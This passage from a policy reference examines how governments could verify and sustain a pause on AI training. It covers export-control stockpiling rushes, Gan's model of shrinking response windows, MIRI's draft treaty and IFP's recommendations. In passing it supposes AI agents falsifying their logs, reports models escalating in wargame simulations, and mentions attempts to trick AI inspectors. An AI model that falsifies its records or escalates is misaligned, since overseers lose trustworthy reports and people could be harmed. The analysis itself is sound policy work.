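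Cheaters can also adapt to a check they know is weak. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably work around the existing prototypes for verifying inference. Governments could probably gain at least a year with more aggressive measures if they introduced them early enough. To do that, they would have to finish the stronger equipment before they needed it.

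One of those measures would require data centres to account for more than 95% of their computation, leaving at most 5% for secret work. Although this standard is demanding, 5% of all monitored computing power is more than three times Plan A's estimate of the share that would remain unmonitored, 1.5%. The 5% would be less dangerous than this comparison suggests, because it would be spread across many sites with limited connections. Still, finding almost every chip would achieve much less if the checks on those chips were loose.

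Another measure is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that secret training cannot accumulate results. In an initial test by Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour, but that would still be too slow.

An early check is still worth having if the alternative is no limit at all, provided governments do not rely on it to detect more than it can. Bandwidth limits might be enough for a short halt in training, during which data centres would run only existing models. They would not be enough for a treaty that allowed only some training, because inspectors would have to know what each training run was for. Plan A needs both kinds of check, since it begins with a halt and later permits training under a ceiling.

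Starting with crude checks is also politically risky. Companies that have adapted to a cheap check may resist paying for a better one, and a few false alarms could discredit verification before better equipment is ready. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting dates for the upgrades, but negotiators would then be promising equipment that engineers had not finished.

### Whether monitoring can hold an agreement together

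Critics of Plan A object that it relies on unfinished systems and that even perfect systems could not make governments want the agreement. The AI Futures Project largely concedes the first objection. In a follow-up post, it says that the capacity to fit existing data centres with equipment that permits only inference is partly under way but needs more work, and it calls for faster development of ways to audit AI without exposing private data.

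In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can detect whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also rejects calling the system "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

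He is right that "trustless" is an overstatement. Fingerprints can prove that an operator changed its records, but not that a government declared every data centre. His argument about motives is also sound, but it leaves out one reason to refuse an agreement, the fear of being cheated, which better monitoring reduces. Better instruments for monitoring underground nuclear tests might have settled the dispute over inspections, but they would not have ended the main nuclear powers' wish to keep testing.

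Plan A does more to reduce the motive to cheat than Friedman's summary suggests. It would put each side's newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed, so a side that broke the agreement would risk losing the advantage it hoped to gain. Plan A also expects the agreement to weaken eventually. Astral Codex Ten argues for achieving the plan's aims within a decade or two, citing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the US–Russian nuclear limits, which held for decades before they lapsed in 2026.

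*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible but has no decision procedures. Suppose American experts think a new model is safe enough to raise the ceiling and Chinese experts disagree. The taps can show whether anyone has exceeded the ceiling, but the two sides would still need a way to decide where to set it.

The plan also calls for full transparency about AI research, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as very hard to achieve. According to the post, a more limited system of third-party audits is more likely. This would be easier for companies to accept, but each government would depend more on auditors it might not trust.

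When a reader asked how the US government would come to adopt the plan, a project member replied in *Additional research for Plan A* that it "probably won't happen regardless of the timeline". He expects political will to grow as AI affects more people, but still wants governments to start as soon as possible because secret projects become much more worrying once an intelligence explosion is well under way.

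## When a delay of months changes the outcome

Whether a few months matter depends on what others can do in that time. Companies can buy goods that a rule will soon forbid, and a rival can secretly overtake a country that is keeping to an agreement. Export controls on chips provide evidence about the first danger. No governments have yet paused AI development by treaty, so researchers can study the second only with models.

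### The rush before a rule applies

On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department announced controls on exports to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. Earlier rules had concentrated on processors, so Chinese firms could still buy HBM in large volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Exporters had until 31 December to comply fully. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in those 29 days, more than 60% of all the HBM it had supplied to China directly. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion.

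Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips. At the same ratio, 7 million stacks would be enough for about 860,000 chips, slightly more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that they expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Less than a month's notice may therefore have postponed the rule's main effect by about a year.

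The estimate comes from a research firm that favours tighter controls. The firm's article says Samsung exported all it could "in that one quarter", so some of the 7 million stacks may have left before the announcement. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had already been buying more HBM since the start of that year because they expected a rule. One of its sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

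Even so, Patel and colleagues expected the rule to constrain China eventually. In September 2025 they forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year, and that its main memory maker, CXMT, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. At that rate CXMT would need three and a half years to make what Samsung shipped in the rush. A year's delay would defeat the rule only if Chinese manufacturers became able to replace the imports in time.

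The rush for chip-making machines is harder to measure. The United States restricted exports of advanced equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. The Dutch government announced its rules in June and required licences from 1 September for some lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. By the end of July, China had imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines that year, more than the $2.36 billion that their manufacturer, ASML, had projected (Shen, 2023). China's imports of all chip-making equipment rose by 93% in the third quarter, to $8.75 billion (TechNode, 2023), and reached $4.3 billion in October, against $2.4 billion a year earlier (Cao, 2023). From July to October, China therefore spent about $6 billion more on imported equipment than in the same months of 2022.

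Much of that increase was probably not a response to the Dutch announcement. ASML (2023) told investors that Chinese customers had placed most of the orders for its 2023 shipments in 2022, and that it had met well under half of Chinese demand over two years. The value of China's equipment imports from the Netherlands rose tenfold in November 2023. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, an analyst quoted in TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023), calculated from ASML's 18-month lead time that customers had placed the orders for that quarter's machines in mid-2022, even before the American rules.

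Zee Business' *Another ASML tool hit by US export curbs* attributes that autumn's exceptional sales to both this backlog and a rush by Chinese customers. China made up 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023. Its share was 49% in the first quarter of 2024, after the curbs began, according to Bloomberg's *China is still ASML's top market despite US chip tool restrictions* (2024). That share should have fallen if the rush had been the main cause. ASML expected the restrictions to affect only 10 to 15% of its potential sales to China (Reuters, 2024), so most of its Chinese business could continue.

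Customers who get a few months' notice of a rule can't order and receive a machine that takes 18 months to deliver, but they can collect what they ordered earlier. Memory chips in a warehouse can ship within days. The size of a rush therefore depends on how much sellers have in stock and how early buyers suspect a rule is coming.

Buyers get more time when allies do not impose export controls together. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American equipment controls six months late or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese companies use the gap to place rush orders for years' worth of machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That total includes machines that no rule covered, so it does not show how much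 of the increase came from late rules.

Governments can shorten the notice they give before a rule takes effect. In October 2023 the United States announced tighter controls on AI chips, to take effect in 30 days. Nvidia reportedly tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then, but within about a week the government told the company that the rule applied immediately. About $5 billion of orders were at stake, according to Fortune (2023).

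Imposing export restrictions without warning does not stop buyers from stockpiling on rumours. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, because they feared a ban. New American restrictions cut the deliveries short in April, but the three companies had already stockpiled billions of dollars' worth, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*.

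Governments would spend years negotiating an AI treaty and months ratifying it, which would give countries time to stockpile computing hardware before it took effect. A treaty that capped each country's computing power could reduce the incentive to stockpile by basing the caps on what each country owned before the talks became public. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct those holdings from old sales records.

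### How long a lead lasts when the leader stops

Once an agreement takes effect, each government has to worry about a breakout, a secret advance by the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, Texas A&M University economist Gan asks how much time a government has to respond to a breakout, and whether an agreement like Plan A can last that long.

His model has a leader and a follower. He measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers that distance in 18 months. The follower is six months behind and advances in two ways. Its own research adds a per month, and ideas spreading from the leader close a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

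T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Catching up takes longer than the original six-month lead because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. Gan takes the six-month lead and a catch-up time of about twelve months from the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much copying must contribute for both figures to be true. In this simple version, copying has to supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. It is inferred from two judgments, and nobody has measured it directly.

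On these assumptions, a leader could pause alone for up to twelve months without losing first place. In Gan's scenario, a pause of that length, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions such as the 75% danger Gan assigned to full-speed development by the leader alone, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

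A leader that slows down instead of stopping must at least match the follower's own research, because the follower can copy only until the two draw level. Gan calculates that the leader would need to devote about 0.85% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devoted only 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But a leader that stayed just above the minimum would finish with almost no lead, and so no time to react to anything unexpected.

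Some domestic safety rules could backfire. A monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. Devoting a constant 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global chance to 41%.

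All these results assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because it can then stop the other's programme. If the other country continues after that, a twelve-month pause by the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The case for a one-sided pause therefore depends heavily on whether the country that finishes first could stop the other.

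### Why the response window shrinks

In a mutual pause both countries stop advancing, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower cheats, the leader needs D months to detect it and another ℓ months to restart its own programme. It keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < T.

The catch-up time T sets the response window, the time a party has to detect a breakout and respond before losing its position. This window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more capacity from its first day, even though the visible gap has not changed.

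The table compares his catch-up times with an invented response that takes seven months, four to detect the breakout and three to restart.

| Month in which the breakout begins | Catch-up time, months | Months to spare with a 7-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 | −1.26 |

A seven-month response is fast enough at month 12. At month 24 it is too slow, because the follower overtakes the leader more than five weeks before the leader restarts. If we interpolate between the rows, the response stops being fast enough shortly after month 18.

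Small delays in the response greatly shorten the time an agreement stays safe. The catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month each month, so every month added to the response shortens the safe part of the pause by roughly four months. If detection took six months instead of four, the total response time would be nine months, and the response would be too slow from about month 10 or 11, about eight months earlier than with four-month detection.

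The one exception to this condition is a pause that is due to end before the leader could respond. The leader then restarts on schedule anyway, so only the time left in the pause counts. A short pause with a fixed end date can therefore work even if inspectors are slow.

### What governments would pay for monitoring

A fast response protects an agreement only if governments are willing to pay for the monitoring that triggers the response. Gan models this as a game between two countries, each of which either develops AI or pauses. Each country values survival at 1 point and sole strategic control at 4 more, and they share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

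| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With monitoring, a cheat that inspectors catch in time gets only 1.0, because the other country restarts. If inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, a cheat escapes detection for w months with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

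e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat, and a shorter window requires more monitoring to offset it. Each country pays 27 points per unit of m. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window that monitoring at this rate can protect is the critical window:

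0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, an agreement with enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing. At month 24, for example, each country would get about 0.7 points from cooperating, compared with 1.0 from racing.

These figures assume that the leader can restart instantly. Gan adds any restart delay to the critical window, so a three-month delay would require a catch-up time of at least 9.89 months, which is available only until about month 7. The seven-month response at month 12 would therefore preserve the leader's lead, but the governments would not pay for enough monitoring to deter the breakout.

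An agreement that passes this test can still leave a large risk of a successful breakout. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout within the twelve-month window to make cheating unprofitable on average. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, inspectors would need 0.192 findings a month (ln(10)/12), about three and a half times the most that either government would pay for. Governments that cared more about not losing the race than about the average outcome might reject the agreement even at month 0.

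Paying for enough monitoring does not guarantee cooperation either, because racing is still each government's best choice if it expects the other to race. The game shows when an agreement could hold, but not whether two suspicious governments would choose it.

### Which conclusions survive other inputs

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. His date of month 18.9 should therefore not be read as a forecast. The table shows how far the date moves when he changes one assumption at a time.

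| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
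| The climb from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a government that cheated to catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months. The follower catches up in 12 months even at the start, so the two governments would never agree.

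Shared safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by 32%. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which becomes 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 points instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting, and governments will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if inspecting the safety research raises the total cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

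The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still, and this happens in every variant Gan tries that has a window. If the two governments also stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. This supports the variant of Plan A that limits the number of chips, though a government would keep any chips it had stockpiled beforehand.

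The model also gives a robust reason to expect close rivals to struggle to keep an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries are equally capable, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes a twelve-month lead, but never starts if a six-month lead is enough.

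Gan's assumptions about risk matter at least as much, and they affect the result in different directions. A race has a 40% chance of catastrophe in his game, but 80% in his simulation of the same race. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused and lose than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible and monitoring cannot deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation is then worthwhile until month 10.4, so the agreement could start too early as well as last too long. If full-speed development by the leader alone carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 0.1.

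The model makes some important simplifications. In the model, every finding is true and public, so false alarms never restart the race. Governments also cannot renew or renegotiate the agreement, though doing so might make it last longer. The leader could cheat too, but the model fixes its window at twelve months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and twelve months of secret progress would be enough to win, the date moves forward to month 12.4.

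### When a few months decide the outcome

In both the rush for memory chips and the shrinking response window, waiting makes it harder for the rule to work, because buyers stockpile more of what it restricts or a potential cheater gains the means to move faster. Without such an effect, a three-month delay loses only three months of protection.

Even with such an effect, a delay changes the outcome only if the response would otherwise have been barely in time. Let M be the time available minus the time the response needs. A delay of x months turns success into failure only if M lies between 0 and x. Nobody knows M exactly, so suppose it follows a normal distribution. The table below uses invented values for this distribution to give the chance that a two-month delay changes the outcome.

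| Expected margin | Uncertain by 4 months (standard deviation) | Uncertain by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 7% |
| 12 months | 0.5% | 4% |

Two months matter a great deal when officials have good information and can tell that they are near the boundary. If their information is poor, the same two months are less likely to be decisive at any particular moment, but officials can rarely rule out that they will be. An indeterminate phase therefore lasts longer when measurements are worse. Gan's dates, which range from month 31.8 to never, suggest that governments considering a pause would have poor information. They would have to guess the rival's computing power, how much it copies and how long their own inspectors need.

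In other situations, a few months would make no difference. One is where it matters only who finishes first. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, which stays frozen for the full 36 months. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research is much slower. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, so slow detection doesn't change the outcome. Gan's concern applies if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

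Other delays are harmless because something else determines the outcome. A Chinese chipmaker that learned of the Dutch rules in June 2023 could not have received a newly ordered ASML machine by January 2024, so announcing the rules a month later would have let few extra newly ordered machines into China. Political opposition can also determine the outcome, as it may have for the AI Diffusion Rule.

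If two countries have equal computing power and a six-month gap in capability, the window is too short for an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, even if the leader can restart instantly. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, but by his formula it would last only about five months.

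## Preparing before agreement is possible

Governments that will not yet accept limits on AI can still pay for work that a later agreement would need. How much time this saves depends on which stage would otherwise finish last. The hypothetical response at the start of this reference took 72 months to get from a warning sign to a working inspectorate. The table adds preparations to that response one at a time, so each row includes the preparations in the rows above it.

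| Preparation added | Text agreed | Treaty in force | Staff ready | Verification ready | Response works in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 60 | 72 | 54 | 72 |
| Staff training starts once there is a text | 42 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| A ready draft halves the talks to 12 months | 30 | 48 | 48 | 54 | 54 |
| Verification work starts at the warning sign | 30 | 48 | 48 | 36 | 48 |
| An agreed trigger removes the six-month wait for talks | 24 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 42 |

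Together the preparations save 30 months, in which METR's time horizon would double seven and a half times at one doubling every four months. The draft shortens the talks by a year but the total by only six months, because the engineering then finishes after the talks. Starting the engineering early would save no time in the first row, but it saves six months once the draft exists.

The remaining 42 months consist of 12 for recognition, 12 for negotiation and 18 for ratification, and are mostly spent waiting for people to agree. It is also optimistic to assume that the draft would halve the length of the talks, since drafting seems to account for little of the delay in past negotiations. If the draft shortened the talks by only three months, the figure in the third row would be 57 months instead of 54.

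### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with notes on the precedents for its articles. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research into better training methods.

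The schedule for finding existing chips shows why preparation matters. At about 10^15 operations a second per H100, a cluster equivalent to N of them reaches the 10^24 limit in

10^24 / (10^15 × N) = 10^9/N seconds.

| Size of cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
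| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The deadlines closely match the time a hidden cluster would need to complete a forbidden run. Inspectors could not reach every large data centre on the first day unless they already knew where to go. MIRI therefore expects governments, before the treaty takes effect, to track clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, prepare secure sites for chips that have to move, and train staff. Companies could install cameras and bandwidth limiters in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

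MIRI also sketches a hypothetical path of six stages, without dates. In the first, the two leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second stage adds secure lines between officials, confidential annual reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. Governments negotiate binding limits only in the third stage and apply them in the fourth. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe, and then its development. The alert channel of September 2026 resembles the secure lines of the second stage, and the two governments agreed to it without first negotiating a general treaty.

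A draft agreement can go out of date before anyone signs it. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, over the four years that Guest allowed for an agreement, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would come to permit models as capable as those that needed 81 (3^4) times as much computation at the start. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says the improvement may be at least tenfold a year, which would make the factor at least 10,000. The rule on small clusters would weaken just as fast. At the threefold rate, work that took 16 chips would take only 16/27 of a chip after three years, so inspectors would have to monitor single chips to get the protection that the 16-chip rule offered in 2025.

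A number in an unsigned draft is easy to update, but the design would be harder to rescue if developers found a way to build frontier models without thousands of specialised chips. MIRI concedes that waiting could weaken its proposal. Some articles, such as the withdrawal clause, should last longer. That clause borrows its grounds for leaving from the Chemical Weapons Convention and requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters or disable them during a 12-month notice period. Negotiators could debate it regardless of how chip technology changes. A government that keeps a draft in reserve would still need to pay somebody to revise it every few months.

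### The text that waited for Kigali

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can take up when politics changes. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 change to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons. The United States had a complete draft years before other governments would accept one.

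The United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed such an amendment in 2009. The parties agreed to work on one in November 2015 and adopted it eleven months later. Having texts to work from probably helped during those eleven months, but it did not make the talks start any sooner. Negotiators still had to bargain over timetables, and India and the Gulf states won a later start than most developing countries.

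Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for a ready-made agreement. States must settle its scope and main obligations in advance, its parts must be adjustable to fit the crisis, and existing bodies must be able to enforce it. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because governments that could agree on the main obligations of an AI treaty would already be well into negotiating it. The paper suggests leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later, but those subjects usually take the longest to negotiate, so a draft without them would save less time than its length suggests.

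### Commitments triggered by a measured event

A government that rejects a limit today might promise to accept one if a specified event occurs. This lets the parties argue about what counts as evidence of the event before anyone knows whose model will provide it. If they also ratified the agreement beforehand, they would only have to enforce it once the event occurred.

IFP asks the US government's AI testing centre to draw up guidelines with "if-then" commitments of this kind. Its example triggers include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, and a set of incidents in which misbehaving AI does more than a fixed amount of harm. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and chips from automated AI research to safety work, defences and wider use of existing models. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to carrying out the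 plan, and thinks most of its value lies in the planning. That makes the guidelines easier to accept, but the argument about whether to act would still begin after a threshold was crossed.

A useful trigger has to come well before the danger. If the response takes R months from the trigger and the time horizon doubles every d months, the trigger must be set at

danger level / 2^(R/d).

Suppose governments feared systems with a 160-hour horizon and needed a year to respond. If the horizon doubled every four months, they would have to act when it reached 20 hours, an eighth of the feared level. If it doubled every three months, they would have to act at 10 hours.

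Companies could dispute the measurement. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that nobody could have shown whether the model had crossed a 20-hour threshold. False alarms also become more likely as governments test more models. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per model, testing 30 models a year would give a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of at least one. Requiring two independent positive tests would cut that to about 1%. But if each test caught 80% of dangerous models, both tests would flag only 64%, and the second test would take time.

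Scholefield and colleagues describe two ways to handle disputed results. One researcher, Righetti, proposes working out what evidence would convince a sceptical official, then designing a test to produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon, which would be more persuasive than a biology quiz but take longer. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe. An inconclusive test would then halt development, whereas under Righetti's approach development would continue. Governments would have to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof, or they could lose the time they had saved to arguments about it.

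A developer could also avoid a trigger by splitting a training run into parts or by not running the test. Triggers therefore depend on reporting duties and access for outside testers, which governments would have to put in place first.

### Plans for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before something goes badly wrong. They argue that a crisis can briefly weaken opposition, and that officials should prepare for that opening. Besides texts drafted in advance, they want a formal emergency role for AI safety institutes, cross-border teams of experts, and domestic emergency powers that take effect under preset conditions. They also recommend holding rehearsals and establishing protocols for shutting down a malfunctioning model.

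Two historical cases suggest that a large disaster is not enough to produce lasting international cooperation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments reformed banking rules fairly quickly, partly because all the major economies had suffered and central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary powers. COVID-19 caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths but led to few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments disputed its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate. These are only two cases, and they differ in many ways. The response to an AI disaster could easily resemble the response to COVID-19 if AI agents had falsified their logs and governments suspected each other of an attack.

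The events of 2026 slightly weaken the paper's pessimism. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues described talks on global AI governance as at a standstill, but the United States and China agreed on an alert channel in September without a catastrophe happening first. The paper does allow for limited cooperation in narrow areas, however, and the alert channel, which has not been defined, is narrow enough to fit that exception.

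People can also ignore preparations that already exist. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in its software. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to lock files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Many organisations had not installed the fix, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, which lost £92 million. The health service's IT body had sent warnings in March and April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on them.

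Each hospital could install the repair without asking anyone abroad, which made it much easier to adopt than a treaty. A crisis plan could likewise fail if no official is required to check that the emergency team exists, its members have clearances and its phone numbers still work.

Even a plan that people use can quickly produce a bad rule. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and some of its surveillance powers came from proposals Congress had earlier declined to pass. Congress set several of these powers to expire, but made most of those permanent in 2006. IFP worries about similar haste over AI, and gives the example of a ban on new data centres, which would also block useful work. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and the public to be able to scrutinise emergency powers. Publishing draft rules before a crisis would help more, because critics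 would have time to find faults.

### Technical groundwork

IFP published 23 recommendations in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP is less certain than the signatories that such development poses a real danger, so it favours measures that cost little or have other benefits if the danger never appears.

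Six of the recommendations concern verification. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. A consortium of government, industry and charitable funders would set targets and share test equipment that individual research teams struggle to afford. A single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

The consortium would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their computers, such as a promise to run finished models but not train new ones. Each team would get a small cluster and try to break its promises without the others noticing. Prizes would go to teams that cheat undetected and to teams that catch others cheating. The contest would expose weaknesses in the equipment before a real treaty depended on it, though IFP accepts that a state would put more effort into cheating than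 any contestant could. A pilot data centre would then test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost.

The United States has prepared verification equipment ahead of a treaty before. It began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959, and launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. Satellites need no permission from the other side, but Chinese engineers would want to examine any verification equipment before it went into a Chinese data centre.

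A government that develops equipment alone could therefore save engineering time but lose some of it building trust. IFP acknowledges that American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, but considers speed more important than international participation at this stage. That is reasonable for early prototypes but riskier for a final design, because engineers could have to start over if a rival rejects it.

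IFP's recommendations for the US–China dialogue could reduce this risk. The two governments would work on shared guidelines for managing very rapid gains in AI capability. There is a precedent for this, since companies from both countries signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The governments would also discuss which verification methods they might use and whether a third party should do the checking. Learning early that China would never accept a certain device could save years of work on it. But IFP also wants much tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Chinese officials might see little reason to help design inspections for a country that is trying to slow China down.

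### What AI could do for negotiators

AI could speed up much of the written work. If drafting and translation take up a share p of a negotiation lasting T months, and AI does them k times faster, the new length is

T × (1 − p + p/k).

Suppose talks take 24 months and drafting takes up 15% of that time. If AI made drafting ten times faster, the talks would take 20.8 months. Even instant drafting would save only 3.6 months. AI could also shorten the legal checks between a political deal and its signature, but votes and legal notice periods would take as long as before.

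Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help people agree on the substance. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study with 5,734 participants in Britain, small groups gave their opinions on political questions. A language model wrote a statement of each group's common ground, then revised it using their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

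The advantage over human mediators was modest, and the participants spoke only for themselves. A diplomat who finds a rival's statement fair still has to follow their government's instructions. The study supports using AI to find wording that both delegations like, but it does not show that their governments would accept the deal sooner.

Officials could also use AI to rehearse a negotiation against a simulated opponent, though an early test was discouraging. In another 2024 study, American researchers had five language models each play the governments of eight invented countries, and all five tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, so today's may behave differently. But a simulated Chinese delegation is useful only if it reacts as the real one would, and officials would have few past AI negotiations to check it against.

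An AI mediator might learn each side's minimum terms in confidence and report only whether a deal is possible. Each side could still gain by overstating its minimum. AI advisers might prolong talks if they showed each government more accurately how much it could win by holding out.

IFP describes a related use in verification, in which an AI inspector would read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This could make inspections more acceptable to governments that fear spying. IFP expects that attempts to trick such inspectors will continue indefinitely, so it would combine the inspectors with other checks. Both governments would also have to trust the same model and confirm that nobody had altered it before either let it see anything valuable.

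## Slowing AI development to gain time

Slowing AI development would postpone the danger until institutions catch up, whereas preparation helps them respond faster. Until 2026, the people calling for a slowdown were mostly academics and critics of the industry. In the summer of 2026, many of the people building the most capable systems joined them.

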